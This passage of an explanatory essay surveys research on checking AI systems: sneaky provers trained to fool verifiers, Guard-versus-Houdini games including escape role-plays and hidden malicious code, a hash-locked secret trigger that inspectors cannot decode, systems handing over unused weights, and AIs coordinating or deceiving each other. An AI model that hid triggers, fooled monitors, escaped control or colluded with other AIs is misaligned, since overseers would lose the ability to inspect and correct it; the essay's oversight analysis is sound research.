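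In the main experiment, the verifier used a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool it. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute was even harder to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks Kirchner and colleagues tried on it succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's later solutions faster and more accurately than its earlier ones, although only a small model had served as the judge in training. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check.

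In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, a verifier the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. The similarity that helps an inspector read a target's activations may also help a dishonest target deceive the inspector. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute also failed, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions.

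### Guards and escape artists

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If these scores are G and H, the Guard's chance of winning is

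1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a Houdini with a 400-point lead leaves the Guard with about 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with a separate measure of general ability, based on which chatbot answers people prefer. Two models of equal general ability can have different scores in a game. If one model scores 200 points higher at finding hidden code than the other does at hiding it, the finder wins 76 per cent of the time. In all four games except the one about hidden code, greater general ability improved a model's play as a Guard more than its play as a Houdini.

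They also estimated how well a chain of Guards would do, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70 per cent chance of success have a 49 per cent chance together. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

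| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play of five turns | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could get 50 per cent by tossing a coin. All four figures are extrapolations from fitted lines. In the games of Backdoor Code that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis did little better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

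Debate, prover-verifier games and these four contests all check answers, arguments or conduct. None of them attempts the harder task of reading a system's goals from its weights. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that a solution can be easy to check even if nobody knows how the prover found it. A target could help an inspector read its goals from its weights only if it first understood those weights itself.

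### A target built to be hard to read

A developer can design a target to present an inspector with the hardest cases. Suppose the developer wants the target to misbehave only in response to a secret prompt. The developer can store only a 128-bit code, computed from the prompt with a one-way function, and have the target run the same function on every prompt and check for a match. An inspector might find this mechanism in the weights and read the stored code, but still be unable to work out the prompt.

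If the function is secure, the inspector can do no better than try one prompt after another. As with the evader's 128-bit key, a month of compute is far too little for that. Doubling the inspector's compute only lets it search for a code one bit longer in the same time, while the developer can easily add another 128 bits.

The inspector would at least know that the target contained a lock, and could refuse to deal with it. In some simple networks, though, a developer can hide even the presence of locked behaviour. An inspector might be unable to tell a network that hides something from one that is merely messy. Refusing every network that is hard to read would exclude nearly all those that hide nothing, since researchers could not fully explain even an ordinary trained network with 432 weights.

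The file might also be the wrong thing to inspect, because a system could hand over weights it does not use or keep its real instructions on a disk. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the possibility that a system changes something in its surroundings before making itself easy to read. An inspector would not find that change in the weights, however thoroughly it studied them.

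### Will advanced AIs read each other's code?

Some writers on AI risk nevertheless expect advanced systems to verify each other this way. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that such systems will avoid conflict by reaching agreements. In the ideal case, they would all read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much they want them. According to the post, it probably won't work quite like this, because an explicit formula may not fully describe an AI's values and an AI might deceive the others about its code.

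Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs could avoid having to inspect each other by jointly building a third, designed to pursue a weighted average of their goals, and handing over everything they own to it. Each would only have to check the new system as it was built, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai later argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that this could make cooperation much easier for AIs than for people.

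Joint construction would help guard against fake files and secret changes. It would not be enough if the new system were a neural network trained by current methods, because the builders could watch every step of the training and still not know what goals the finished network had. They would need either a way to read those goals from the weights or a way to write them down before building the system.

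*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* accepts that the first such systems may be unreadable lists of numbers, but argues that superintelligent ones could learn to state their own values formally and then build a successor that provably served them all. The post also argues that better reasoners will reason increasingly alike, so that each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. Prediction between equals would then take little computation, but two systems that reason identically can still have different goals, and neither would learn the other's goals this way.

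Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, does not expect reading each other's code to matter much for early cooperation between AIs. He thinks these systems will probably be messy and will have to study each other as people would, by watching behaviour and using similar tools. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, doubts that proving things about another system is computationally feasible when its "source code" is a neural network. A reply suggests that superintelligences might eventually not be neural networks of this kind.

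Current evidence favours the doubters. Gross and colleagues needed a lot of human effort to prove the accuracy of very small networks, and nobody has proved anything comparable about the goals of a large one. But this evidence concerns today's networks and methods, while Yudkowsky and Dai describe systems that could redesign themselves. Leskelä suggests that early AIs might be poor at making credible promises and later ones much better, because systems that gain from being trusted would have a reason to rebuild themselves to be more readable.

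Peers will often lack access to each other's weights. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory of programs that read each other to systems that can only question each other, or that know only that they belong to the same family of models. Even full access may not lead to cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language models behaved both cooperatively and deceptively in games where they could read each other's programs. It also cites work showing that simulating another system can leave everyone worse off by making new threats possible.

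Leskelä considers a larger system that would arbitrate by checking the intentions of AIs that cannot read each other. She doubts that size alone would be enough, since people cannot predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its much smaller brain. She also mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but this example is weaker than it seems because scientists lack a full record of how strong the worm's connections are, while an inspector of a neural network has every weight.

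The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the systems it checked became more capable, and it might cost more than their agreements were worth. Leskelä's alternative needs no larger system. Suppose A and B can read each other because they share many parts, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C could then verify an agreement through B, although neither can read the other. Such chains become less reliable as they get longer. If each link is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all the links in a three-link chain are right only 73 per cent of the time.
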